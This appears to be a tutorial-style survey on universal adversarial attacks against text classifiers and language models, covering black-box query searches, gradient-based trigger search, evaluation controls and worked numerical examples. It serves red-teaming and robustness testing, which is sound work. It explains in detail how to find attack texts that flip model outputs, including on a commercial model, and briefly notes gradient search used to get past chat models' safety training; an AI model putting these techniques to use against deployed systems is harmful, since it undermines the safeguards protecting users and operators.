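# Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Models and Their Use in Probing Model Behaviour

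## What universal attacks on text models are

A universal adversarial attack on a text model is one short piece of text, or one learned way of rewriting, that makes the model give wrong answers on many different inputs. Once a tester has found it, they can apply it to inputs that were not used in the search. In the simplest case, the attack is a fixed sequence of a few tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model splits its input. The tester puts this sequence in front of every film review or news article, and a classifier that used to label them correctly now mislabels them. Papers call the sequence a trigger, a prefix or a suffix; here, "attack text" means any of these. The model under test is the target model.

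In a black-box attack, the tester sees only the model's outputs and must use them to find texts that make the model fail. Anyone who calls a commercial model over the internet is in this position, as is an auditor without the model's weights.

### How a model sorts text

A text classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list. It turns each token into a vector of numbers (an embedding), combines the vectors into a representation of the whole text, and computes a score for each label. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the classifier returns the most probable label. A common way to build a classifier is to take an encoder such as BERT, a network that maps text to vectors, and train it further on labelled examples (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Much of the research on attacks uses two tasks, sentiment analysis and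 natural language inference. In natural language inference, the model gets a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

A language model has no list of labels. It gives a probability to every possible next token. To get a classifier out of it, Jurafsky and Martin place the sentence in a prompt that asks for its sentiment, then compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". Yes/no questions work the same way, with one complication: "yes" has several spellings. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* (2025) adds them up, so that the score of label y on input x is

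ℓ(y | x) = log Σ p(s | x), summed over all spellings s of y,

and the label with the highest score wins. Suppose a model gives "yes" 0.20, "Yes" 0.15, "no" 0.30 and "No" 0.02. On the lower-case words alone the answer is no; on the sums it is yes, by 0.35 to 0.32. A tester who scores a single spelling can therefore record a flipped answer where only the capital letter changed.

Language models are also biased towards some labels before they receive any input. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) measure this bias by scoring each label after a bare "The answer is:", and then subtract it. Otherwise, they argue, one can't separate the effect of the attack text from the model's existing bias towards "yes".

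Some newer models return only the probabilities of the allowed answers. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacks one of these, a commercial model called Jev. Jev takes a developer's question and a text to judge, and returns a probability for each allowed answer.

### From one input to all inputs

*Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example for text as an altered input that gets a different label from the original, although a human reader would put both in the same class. The alteration may insert, change or remove words. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker has chosen in advance. The general idea is older than deep learning. NIST, the US standards agency, traces it in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks to work on spam filters in 2004 and, in a looser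 form, to 1988.

Write f(t; x) for the target model's output when attack text t accompanies input x, and y for the correct label. The loss L(y, f(t; x)) is a number that grows as the model's probability for the correct label shrinks. Usually it is the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of that probability: about 0.1 when the correct label has probability 0.9, and 2.3 when it has 0.1. For a universal untargeted attack the tester looks for

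t* = argmax over t of E[ L(y, f(t; x)) ],

the text with the highest expected loss over inputs x from a dataset. An attack on one input has no expectation in it. The tester maximises the loss for that x alone and starts again from nothing for the next one. For the targeted version, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, minimise the expected loss of the label they want to see.

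With only two labels, an untargeted attack is awkward because the same words would have to turn positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. Wallace and colleagues instead ran two targeted searches, one in each direction.

The tester can't average over every possible input, so they average over a sample, then use held-out inputs that played no part in the search to test whether the result carries over. Liu and colleagues searched on ten documents per dataset, and the resulting texts flipped 43% of unseen documents, while a neutral note in the same place flipped none.

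In practice, a universal attack takes less work to apply to each new input than an attack made for a single input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) explains that attacking a single image requires solving a new optimisation problem with full knowledge of the model, while a universal perturbation only has to be added to the image. With a paid service, a universal attack saves queries. Once Liu and colleagues had an attack text for Jev, they could add it to a new document without querying Jev first.

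Besides a fixed text, a tester can reuse a rewriting policy, a learned rule that is trained once and edits each input differently. For example, the attacker model in *RL-ATTACK* (2026) replaces the tokens at selected positions with its own words, which depend on the document.

### What the tester can see

NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. For creating attack texts, the most important part of this knowledge is the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if the embedding of each attack token changed slightly. The attacker can use it to identify promising words before trying any of them.

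A tester with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Under score access, these include probabilities, so the tester can see progress before the answer changes, for example when a candidate lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.70. Under label-only access, the model returns just its final answer, and the same candidate looks no different from a useless one until a later version of it changes that answer. NIST calls attacks under these two conditions "score-based" and "decision-based". Label-only access hinders a universal search somewhat less than an attack on one input, because the tester tries every candidate on many inputs and can measure progress by the share of answers that change.

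A tester without access to the target's gradients can also use gradients to find an attack text on a substitute model that they own, then hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

The label "black-box" is worth checking when a paper uses it, because the attack may need outputs that some systems don't return. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* treats a frozen model as a black box that only supplies scores, but one of those scores is the probability the model assigns to the attack text as a piece of language. Jev, for example, does not return that probability.

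### Why text is harder than images

An image is a grid of numbers, and any small change to the numbers gives another image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could therefore follow the gradient in tiny steps and cap the total size of the change so that people would hardly see it. Text cannot be changed in tiny steps, because no word lies halfway between "good" and "great", and a step along the gradient from one word's embedding usually ends at a point that matches no word. The tester has to choose from a finite but large set of possible attack texts. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible texts of four tokens.

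The other difficulty is that an attack can change the text's meaning. A single "not" can reverse a review, so limiting the number of changed words doesn't solve the problem. Adding text instead of editing it helps because the original stays intact, but the added text can still express an opinion. If putting "amazing" in front of a bad review changed the model's prediction, that would show little about the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a word list to exclude all sentiment words from their sentiment attacks, and Liu and colleagues excluded any word that names the subject of the question, such as "team" or "league" for a question about sport.

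In natural language inference the problem is worse. When Wallace and colleagues put the word "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, a model labelled 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions. But a person who sees "nobody" before "a man is sleeping" might well call that a contradiction too, so it is unclear from the percentage how many of these flips are errors.

### Policy, reward and query budget

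Without gradients, the tester has to rely on trial and error, which many black-box methods treat as reinforcement learning, where a program improves by using the scores its attempts receive. A generator produces the candidate attacks. It may be a neural network or a simple table like the one in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models*, which has one row per position in the attack text and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row holds the probabilities of choosing each token at that position, and drawing one token from every row produces a candidate. These probabilities are the policy, the rule by which the program picks its next attempt, and training shifts them towards tokens that have scored well.

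The reward is a number that measures how well an attack has done. By default, *RL-ATTACK* uses the drop in the target model's probability for the correct label, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.35 gives a reward of 0.60. The choice of reward affects which attack text the search selects. Suppose there are three reviews, each with probability 0.9 on the correct one of two labels. Attack text A lowers the first review's probability to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged, while attack text B lowers all three to 0.4. B flips three answers and A flips only one, but the average cross-entropy is 2.37 for A and 0.92 for B, so a search that maximises the loss would select A. The average drop in probability is 0.30 for A and 0.50 for B, so this reward ranks B higher, as most testers would want.

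The query budget is the number of times the tester may call the target model. NIST names the number of queries as the primary challenge of black-box attacks, and reports that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000. A universal search multiplies the number of queries because it tests each candidate on several inputs. Liu and colleagues score each candidate on ten documents, at one query per document, so a budget of 20,000 queries would cover 2,000 candidates. Using more inputs per candidate gives a steadier estimate of the expected loss but leaves fewer candidates to try. Measuring the attack on held-out inputs takes two more queries per input, one without the attack text and one with it.

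### Measuring an attack

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 film reviews right. When the attack text is added, it gets 36 of those 90 wrong, and the other 10 stay wrong. The attack success rate counts only inputs that the model originally answered correctly, so it is 36 out of 90, or 40%. Accuracy falls from 90% to 54%, a drop of 36 percentage points. Many papers write this change as attacked minus clean accuracy, here −0.36, so a more negative number means a stronger attack.

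If the same attack text also happens to correct 5 of the model's 10 original errors, the success rate is still 40%, but accuracy ends at 59%. Reporting only the accuracy drop therefore makes the attack look weaker than it was.

Work on images mostly uses another measure, the fooling ratio. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the share of inputs whose prediction changes, whether or not it was correct. In the two cases above it is 36% and 41%. The targeted version, the share of inputs that end up with the chosen label, needs more careful interpretation because it includes inputs that already had that label. If a model already labels half of the reviews negative, an attack text meant to make reviews negative scores 50% even if it has no effect.

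### Where the idea came from

Universal attacks began with images. In a 2017 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one faint pattern per network from 10,000 training images. Adding the pattern to 50,000 other images changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of them, depending on the network. A pattern computed from only 500 images still fooled one network on more than 30% of unseen images. The patterns also worked on networks they weren't made for. One made for the network VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of five other networks.

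Behjati and colleagues, including two researchers from that paper, then applied the idea to text, in what they believed was the first universal attack on text classifiers. Their method starts from random words, moves each word's embedding along the gradient, replaces it with the nearest real word and repeats this over many inputs. They attacked an LSTM (a type of network that processes text one word at a time) that sorted news into four categories. Adding one word to the start of every article cut its accuracy from 93% to 50%. Adding five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so the choice of words matters far more than their presence.

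The one-word result depends on the word's position and the model. The same model kept 89% accuracy when the word was at the end of the article, and a version that processes text in both directions also kept 89% with the word at the start. With three words at the start, the difference between models mostly disappeared, and all three networks in the study fell below 30%. Accuracy can't fall much further this way because the attack pushed nearly every article into the science and technology category, and a model that always gives the same label is still right a quarter of the time when there are four equally common labels.

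In work published the same year, Wallace and colleagues used a gradient-guided search over tokens to attack a wider range of tasks, including natural language inference, reading comprehension and text generation. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

### Security and analysis

Wallace and colleagues gave two reasons to care whether an attack is universal, one of which is security. An attacker needs no access to the model when using the attack, and whoever finds an attack text can share it with people who could not have found it themselves. NIST lists an example that doesn't involve language, in which researchers found a universal attack on Cylance's commercial malware detector.

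The other reason to study universal attacks is that they can reveal how a model behaves in general. If changing a word flips the model's prediction for one review, the cause may be peculiar to that review, but a text that flips the predictions for thousands cannot depend on the wording of any one of them. It therefore points to a pattern that the model applies across reviews. Wallace and colleagues used their attack words to confirm that inference models exploit biases in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs on which they were trained. The behaviour of the news classifier that Behjati and colleagues attacked is consistent with this. It was vulnerable to technical vocabulary, which rarely occurs in the other three categories, and that is probably why one such word could outweigh the rest of an article.

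## Setting up a black-box test

The success rate of an attack depends heavily on rules that the tester sets before the search begins. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that kept the search procedure of TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, and tightened only its limits on changes to meaning and grammar. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Readers need to know these rules to interpret a reported success rate.

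### Where the attacker writes and what the model returns

The attack should have only the access that a real attacker would have. Jev receives the question and the text in separate fields, and Liu and colleagues changed only the text, because the sender of an email can't control the question asked about it. The choice of field matters even for crude attacks. A plain request for the wrong answer changed the probability of the correct one by less than 0.3 percentage points when placed in the email, but lowered it by 8.4 points when placed in the question.

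Most language models receive the question and the text in one prompt, so the tester has to choose where to insert the attack text. Soor and colleagues put it after the whole formatted prompt, directly before "The answer is:". Someone who submits a film review to a finished application usually can't write there, so these results apply to an attacker who controls the end of the prompt.

The tester may see more of the model's output than the attacker does. A company can read its own classifier's probabilities even if its website shows customers only the label. Using the probabilities makes the search stronger and better shows the worst case, while a label-only test shows what an outsider could achieve with the same number of queries. It also helps to record the model version with every request, as Liu and colleagues did, because a provider may replace the model between the search and the measurement.

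### Which kind of universality to test

A fixed attack text is the simplest option. Others can check it easily, and the tester can delete its words one by one to see which of them matter. But every attacked input contains the same words, so a filter can look for them. *A universal adversarial policy for text classifiers* (2022) adds that the inputs become noticeably unnatural. It proposes a rewriting policy that picks synonym replacements for each text, and the policy worked on new texts after training on as few as 500. Checking a policy takes more than checking one phrase, however, because it edits each input differently.

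Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, tested something else: one small vector δ that they add to the embedding of every token, whatever the token is. They look for

max over δ of (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the classifier's loss and xᵢ + δ is text i with δ added to each embedding. The limit ε keeps the vector much shorter than a typical token embedding. Their algorithm moves δ along the gradient and shrinks it back whenever it exceeds the limit. With ε = 0.2, the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier fell from 92.9% to 58.5%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 93.1%.

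This test needs access to the model's internals, both to compute the gradients used to find δ and to apply δ to the embeddings. It suits a tester who owns the model and wants to know how sensitive it is to small shifts, but a tester can't send δ to a service that accepts only text. Gao and Oates turned their vectors back into words by replacing one token per sentence with the nearest neighbour of its shifted embedding. In a task of judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed", and the classifier changed its answer to "unacceptable", which is correct for the new sentence.

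### Keeping the correct answer fixed

A changed answer is an error only if the original answer is still right. For topic questions, Liu and colleagues use lists of forbidden word stems. The stem "athlet" on the sports list, for example, blocks both "athlete" and "athletics". Such a list fails when the tester forgets a word. "Goalkeeper" would get past the sports list in an attack meant to make other news look like sport. A list of allowed words is safer, and Liu and colleagues in effect have one too, since their search draws most of its words from about 110 entries such as "question", "category" and "therefore".

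For some topic questions the guarantee is strict. If an email mentions a machine learning course, adding text cannot remove the mention. Asking what a text is about is nearly as safe, provided the added text is short and introduces no subject of its own. The guarantee weakens when the original is very short. In one of the datasets Liu and colleagues used, the documents are single questions averaging 15 tokens, and the attack text could be up to 32 tokens long.

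Sentiment allows no such guarantee, because the added words become part of the review and can change its sentiment. The usual precaution is to exclude words listed in a sentiment lexicon, as Wallace and colleagues did. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) also used a lexicon in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, but one of the texts their search found for making a classifier label positive reviews negative still contains "accident", "forced" and "empty". A lexicon also misses opinions expressed in neutral words, such as "I left after ten minutes". Liu and colleagues therefore left film reviews out of their totals, although their attack text flipped 13 of 30.

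When a language model acts as the classifier, the attack text might contain the wrong label, such as "yes". Soor and colleagues prevent this with a mask, which sets the score of every label token to minus infinity so the search can never choose it. The mask does not stop other words that change the meaning, such as "nobody" in natural language inference. Because it blocks only single tokens, a search may also be able to spell a blocked word from fragments, so the tester should check the finished text as well.

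Similarity scores are meant to measure the change of meaning directly. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, attacked a fact-checking model that decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Adding one word to the front of supported claims lowered the model's F1 (a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 1) from 0.938 to an average of 0.060. But many of the strongest words were negations such as "nothing", which made the claims false and "refuted" the right answer. When the search also had to keep the similarity score between the old and new claims high, negations fell from 8 to 1 of the 18 strongest words across all attack directions, and F1 on supported claims rose to 0.702. Much of the attack's original success therefore probably came from the model correctly refuting claims that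 the added word had made false.

Similarity scores drop only slightly when the meaning is reversed. Supported claims with the first set of words in front still had an average similarity of 4.27, against 5.13 with nothing added. Morris and colleagues found the same problem with synonym swaps. They asked people how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". Two attacks that enforce similarity limits scored 3.28 and 2.70. In one case, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The wording of the question matters, because people may call two sentences "similar" when they differ by one decisive word.

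Someone therefore has to read the flipped inputs. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) compares the labels people give to attacked texts with those they give to the originals, so that ordinary human mistakes don't count against the attack. In *EST-PRM* (2026), a test of models that grade the steps of mathematical solutions, for example, three annotators checked 500 altered solutions without knowing the type of attack or the model's scores. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the analysis left out the invalid cases.

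Language models can judge more cheaply than people whether an attack leaves the correct answer unchanged. *S1-Evo* (2026) used three of them to assess 400 successful attacks on decision models, and on average they rated the correct answer as unchanged in 96.75% of cases. However, the attack text may mislead these judges as well as the target model, so people should check at least a sample.

### How natural the text has to be

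Whether the attack text should have to be fluent depends on who or what sees the input before the model does. If emails go straight to a classifier, gibberish is a realistic attack, and requiring fluent text only makes the test weaker. If a moderator reads the emails first, an attack using text that any moderator would block shows little about the risk.

A fluency penalty can make attack text more natural. The reward in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* shrinks as the attack text becomes less probable under the target model. Such penalties don't guarantee readable text. Soor and colleagues used one, and their attack texts still mix pieces of code with unrelated English words.

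Song and colleagues measured fluency with a separate language model, GPT-2, which a tester can also do without access to the target's text probabilities. They ranked their candidates by

m₁ + 0.05 m₂,

where m₁ is the target's accuracy under attack, m₂ is the average cross-entropy per token under GPT-2, and lower is better for both. One unit of cross-entropy thus offsets five percentage points of accuracy. Their eight-word attack text left the target with 27% accuracy on positive reviews, compared with 16% for a less natural text found by the method of Wallace and colleagues.

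The tester can measure detection by machine or by people. Simple automatic checks, such as word frequency, can catch many attacks. The words in one attack text from Wallace and colleagues had an average frequency of 14 in the review dataset, against 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. In the human test by Song and colleagues, raters judged 44% of the inputs attacked with the new method natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unaltered texts. Without the figure for unaltered texts, the 44% would look worse than it is. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), on automated peer review, uses a stricter test in which readers first try to pick out the attacked papers, and are then told that a paper contains an attack and asked to find the paragraph. Synonym swaps were hard to spot even when readers knew the paper contained an attack.

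### Inputs, controls and repeated queries

A careful test uses separate inputs for the search, for choosing among finished attack texts, and for the final measurement. Gao and Oates, for instance, trained their vector on 90% of the training data, used the other 10% to decide when to stop, and measured the result on evaluation data used in neither step.

Testers are most likely to skip the middle set, which can inflate the reported success rate. Suppose 20 searches each produce a text that would flip 40% of inputs in the long run. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will flip about 17 of 30 inputs, or 57%. A tester who uses the final inputs both to pick the winner and to report its score would overstate the attack's success rate by about 17 percentage points.

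Each control deals with a different explanation for the flips:

- Inputs with no added text show how often the answer is wrong or changes by itself.
- Neutral text of equal length shows whether any addition in that place would do.
- Random words show whether any gibberish would do.
- The text from which the search started shows what the search contributed.

Liu and colleagues' starting text flipped 2 of 30 emails, and the text their search produced flipped 14. Their neutral note did not control for length, because it was only a few words long and the attack texts for their nine main datasets had 10 to 27 tokens. Shuffled versions of the attack texts were a better control for length, and they flipped nothing.

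Search results also depend partly on chance. Soor and colleagues ran each experiment three times, whereas Liu and colleagues ran only one universal search per dataset, so we don't know how much a second search would have changed their result.

Some models also return different probabilities for identical requests. For attacked emails, Jev's probabilities varied with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. If the true average probability of the wrong answer is 0.47 and the standard deviation is 0.03, a single query will exceed 0.5 about 16% of the time. Over thousands of candidates, that produces many false successes. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the query three times for each promising candidate and required the answer to flip at least twice. On held-out inputs, they took the majority answer from ten queries, which in this example would cut the false successes from 16% to about 0.2%.

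### Example: a news-topic classifier

Suppose the target model sorts news into world, sport, business, and science and technology, and returns a probability for each. The attacker runs a website whose articles the model sorts, so they control the articles but not the categories. The tester limits the attack to one fixed text of up to 20 tokens, added to the end of every article, and aims to stop the model from labelling sports articles as "sport". The reward is the average drop in the probability of "sport".

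The tester must forbid words related to any of the four topics, because a phrase about share prices could make "business" a defensible answer. The search is therefore limited to a short list of words unrelated to any topic. The phrase doesn't need to be fluent, since nobody reads the articles before they are classified.

The tester then runs the classifier once on a few hundred sports articles, keeps those it labels correctly, and draws three separate groups at random.

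| Stage | Articles | Texts tried | Queries per article and text | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 10 | 3 searches of 1,000 candidates | 1 | 30,000 |
| Selection | 20 | best text from each search | 3 | 180 |
| Final measurement | 30 | chosen text and four controls | 10 | 1,500 |

An article counts as flipped if the classifier gives it a label other than "sport" in at least six of its ten queries. Two people who don't know the classifier's answers then check that the flipped articles are still about sport. The tester also tries the text on articles from the other categories, to see whether it simply pushes every article into one of them.

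Suppose the attack text flips the model's verdict on 12 of the 30 articles, or 40%. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%. If the true rate were 23%, 12 or more flips would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 59%, 12 or fewer would be equally rare. Querying the model ten times per article makes each verdict more reliable, but the sample size is still 30.

If the neutral text flips none of the same articles, its interval is 0% to 12%. The two texts then differ on 12 articles, all flipped only by the attack text. If the texts were equally effective, the chance of all 12 favouring the attack text would be 1 in 4,096, so even this small sample is enough to show that the attack text has an effect. The size of the effect is much less certain. Measuring 300 articles would take 13,500 more queries. If the attack text flipped 120 of them, its interval would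 narrow to about 34% to 46%.

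## Finding an attack text with gradients

In the news example, the tester had to query the classifier to learn anything about a phrase. A tester who has the model's weights can first use gradients to estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary. Researchers often compare new universal attacks with a gradient-based search, usually the one Wallace and colleagues published in 2019.

### Estimating a swap without trying it

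The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an attack on single texts that looks for the one character whose replacement would most increase a classifier's loss. Trying every replacement takes one forward pass (one run of the model) each, so an article of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 would need about 14,000 passes. HotFlip estimates the effects of all the replacements with one forward pass and one backward pass, the computation that produces the gradient. On a news classifier, changing about 4% of an article's characters usually produced a wrong label.

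HotFlip searches for a new attack for each article. Wallace and colleagues used the same estimate but averaged the gradient over many inputs to find a single universal attack text.

Suppose the tester wants the model to label positive film reviews as negative. They choose a length for the attack text, say three words, and start with a repeated neutral word, such as "the the the". They put this text in front of every review in a batch of positive ones, run the model, and average the loss for the label "negative". A lower average loss means the model is, on average, closer to labelling the reviews negative. A backward pass then gives the gradient of the average loss with respect to the embedding of each attack word.

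If an attack word has embedding e and a possible replacement has embedding e′, the estimated change in the loss is

(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient at e, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. The tester computes this for every word in the vocabulary, which for all the models in the 2019 study cost less than one forward pass. The words with the most negative values go on a shortlist. Wallace and colleagues kept 20 words per position for sentiment and 40 for natural language inference.

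The shortlist contains only guesses, so the tester tries each of its words in the attack text, runs the model on the batch, and keeps the word with the lowest actual loss. They work through the positions from left to right, then repeat the procedure with new batches until the text stops improving. With a vocabulary of 30,000, trying every word in each of three positions would take 90,000 runs over the batch. A shortlist of 20 words per position reduces that to 60, plus the gradient computation.

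Keeping only the best word at each position can discard a word that would have combined well with the next one. Beam search keeps several partial texts instead. With a beam of five, the tester keeps the five best choices for the first position, tries 20 words in the second position for each, and cuts the resulting 100 texts back to five. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search barely helped with classification, while testing more candidates per position helped a great deal. They used a beam of one in their word-level attacks.

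If a model splits words into fragments, the tester has to turn the attack text back into a string and split it again after a swap, because the model may divide that string into different tokens from the ones the search chose. Wallace and colleagues rarely had trouble with this mismatch in texts of three to six tokens.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same search for the opposite purpose, to find words that help a language model do a task. It used one batch of data to shortlist candidate words, a separate batch to choose between them, and held-out examples to decide which text from the whole search to keep. The basic recipe doesn't require this separation, but it makes a word less likely to be chosen because it happens to suit one batch.

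Their best prompt for judging film reviews with the model RoBERTa added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. It reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. Nonsense words therefore don't show that a text was made as an attack. The search produces them whether the aim is to help the model or make it fail, because nothing in the loss favours readable words.

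### One replacement, worked through

This example uses embeddings with two coordinates, though real ones have hundreds. Suppose the current attack word is "the", with embedding (1, 2), and the average loss for "negative" is 2.0. The gradient is (−1, −0.5), so increasing either coordinate slightly would lower the loss. The vocabulary has three other words. The last column shows invented results of running the model with each one.

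| Word | Embedding e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| copper | (6, 3) | (5, 1) | −5.5 | −3.5 | 2.9 |
| seldom | (0, 4) | (−1, 2) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

For "copper", the estimated change is 5 × (−1) + 1 × (−0.5) = −5.5. The loss can't fall that far, because it started at 2.0 and cross-entropy is never negative. The gradient is the slope at "the", and the estimate assumes that slope stays constant all the way to "copper", but the real loss starts rising before that point.

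A tester who trusted the estimate would choose "copper" and make the attack worse. With a shortlist of two, the tester would reject "copper" after the real check and choose "river". "Seldom" is the best word, but only a shortlist of three would include it. Real checks can therefore correct an overly optimistic estimate, but they can't recover a good word that isn't on the shortlist.

### How far to trust the estimate

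Both kinds of error occur in practice. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used the same linear estimate in *GlitchMiner* to look for glitch tokens, which language models fail to repeat when asked. They applied it only to the 32 tokens nearest to the current one, and generally found fewer glitch tokens as they widened this neighbourhood. Restricting the search to nearby tokens is less useful for an attack text, which may have to replace "the" with a completely unrelated word.

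In 2023, Greedy Coordinate Gradient used gradient search to get past chat models' safety training. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined the estimate it uses to rank replacement tokens, but in a different task: finding texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. When they drew replacements from the 1,024 top-ranked tokens, one near the top of that list was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, though the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When they drew from the whole vocabulary instead, well-ranked tokens helped more often than others. The estimate is therefore better than chance, but too noisy to justify trying only a few top-ranked tokens.

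In the same experiments, runs from an identical starting text typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text, so it is probably worth running the search several times when testing a language model. By contrast, Wallace and colleagues had found that different starting texts led to a similar final loss in their smaller models.

Behjati and colleagues used the gradient differently, stepping along it and taking the nearest real word. If the step is small, the nearest word is often the one the search started from, so the text doesn't change. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, compared the two approaches on positive film reviews, which their model labelled with 91.0% accuracy. Three words from the nearest-word method lowered accuracy to 68.0%, while three from the linear estimate lowered it to 8.6%.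 In comparisons of attacks, a baseline named after Wallace and colleagues may be the weaker nearest-word method. Soor and colleagues, for example, describe their version of this baseline as choosing the tokens nearest in embedding space.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also drew candidates at random and ranked them by their real loss. This reduced the model's accuracy to 11.3%, almost as low as with gradients. But they allowed sentiment words, and the random search returned "pointless sooooo lifeless". Many such words will turn a review negative, so a random search soon finds some. It is also doubtful whether the model is wrong to change its answer when these words are added.

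When Song and colleagues excluded sentiment words, the gradient made a much bigger difference. The best of 256 random three-word texts reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 49.2%, while the gradient search of Wallace and colleagues reduced it to 18.9%. Part of this gap may be because the random search tried only 256 texts. For entailment pairs in natural language inference, however, the best of 256 random texts reduced accuracy to 0.4%, so low accuracy on these pairs is little evidence of a good search method.

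### The results of 2019

Wallace and colleagues searched for attack texts on development data and measured the results on separate test data. The words "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another three words cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer attack texts lowered accuracy further. On positive reviews, accuracy was about 46% with one word and about 13% with ten.

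They also attacked a sentiment model built on ELMo, a network that gives a word a different embedding in each context. It has no fixed list of word embeddings to search, so they chose characters instead of words. One made-up four-character word lowered the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

The attack on natural language inference placed one word in front of the hypothesis and averaged the gradients of two models to favour words that worked on both. "Nobody" cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%. The attack also works without a negation, which might change the correct answer. "Championship" left both models below 1% accuracy on entailment pairs, and one of them labelled 98.4% of those pairs neutral. Accuracy fell much less on contradiction pairs, where the five strongest words lowered it by an average of 8 points for one model and 18 for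 the other.

These figures are for small models. Song and colleagues later attacked two inference models, and a version of one has 14.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Current language models have billions. The figures show what the search could do in 2019, but they don't predict how a current model would fare.

### Searching among natural phrases

Wallace and colleagues' search chooses words one at a time, so it has no way to produce a phrase. Song and colleagues used the gradient to steer a text generator as it wrote the attack text.

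Their generator builds on an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a sentence into a vector and a decoder turns the vector back into a sentence. The space of these vectors is the latent space. A further network learns to turn random noise into vectors that resemble those of real sentences. Feeding in a noise vector n therefore produces a fairly fluent phrase, and changing n slightly may produce a different one. The search changes n rather than the words:

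n₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Π[ nₜ + η ∇L ].

Here L is the target model's loss on the correct label, η is the step size, and Π projects the result back to within a distance ε of the starting noise. The value of ε determines how natural the phrases are. If it is too small, the search can reach only a few phrases, and if it is too large, the noise no longer resembles what the generator was trained on and the text becomes incoherent. Song and colleagues tried values from 2 to 50 and chose 10.

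They took 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points, then ranked the finished phrases by the combination of target accuracy and GPT-2 fluency described earlier. The ranking barely weakened the attack and made the text much more fluent. Without it, accuracy on positive reviews was 26.8% instead of 27.0%, and the cross-entropy per token under GPT-2 was 8.80 instead of 6.85.

Searching with gradients worked much better than sampling phrases at random. On negative reviews, the best of 256 random phrases from the same generator lowered accuracy to 39.7%, while the phrase found with gradients lowered it to 8.6%. The older word-by-word search still did better, at 2.9%. Among the 256 phrases aimed at negative reviews, fluency and success were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08, so a tester who generates many candidates can often find one that is both fluent and effective. But all of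 these phrases came from a generator trained to write sentences, so the correlation doesn't measure how much effectiveness the attack lost by ruling out gibberish.

Fluent attack texts also make it harder to keep the correct answer fixed, because a phrase that makes sense is more likely to assert something. For inference, one phrase Song and colleagues found was "there is no", which cut accuracy on neutral pairs from 86.5% to 2.5%. Placed before a hypothesis, it reads as a denial, so "contradiction" may be a reasonable answer. To get more natural text from the word-by-word search, Arockiaraj and colleagues filtered its candidates by part of speech and added a GPT-2 penalty. The result, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is a more obvious case, because a positive review that begins with those words is no longer clearly positive.

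### Blending words with the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation

The linear estimate can be misleading because replacing one word with another changes the text in a single large step. Soor and colleagues avoid such steps during training by letting each position in the attack text hold a mixture of words and using the gradient to adjust the mixture gradually.

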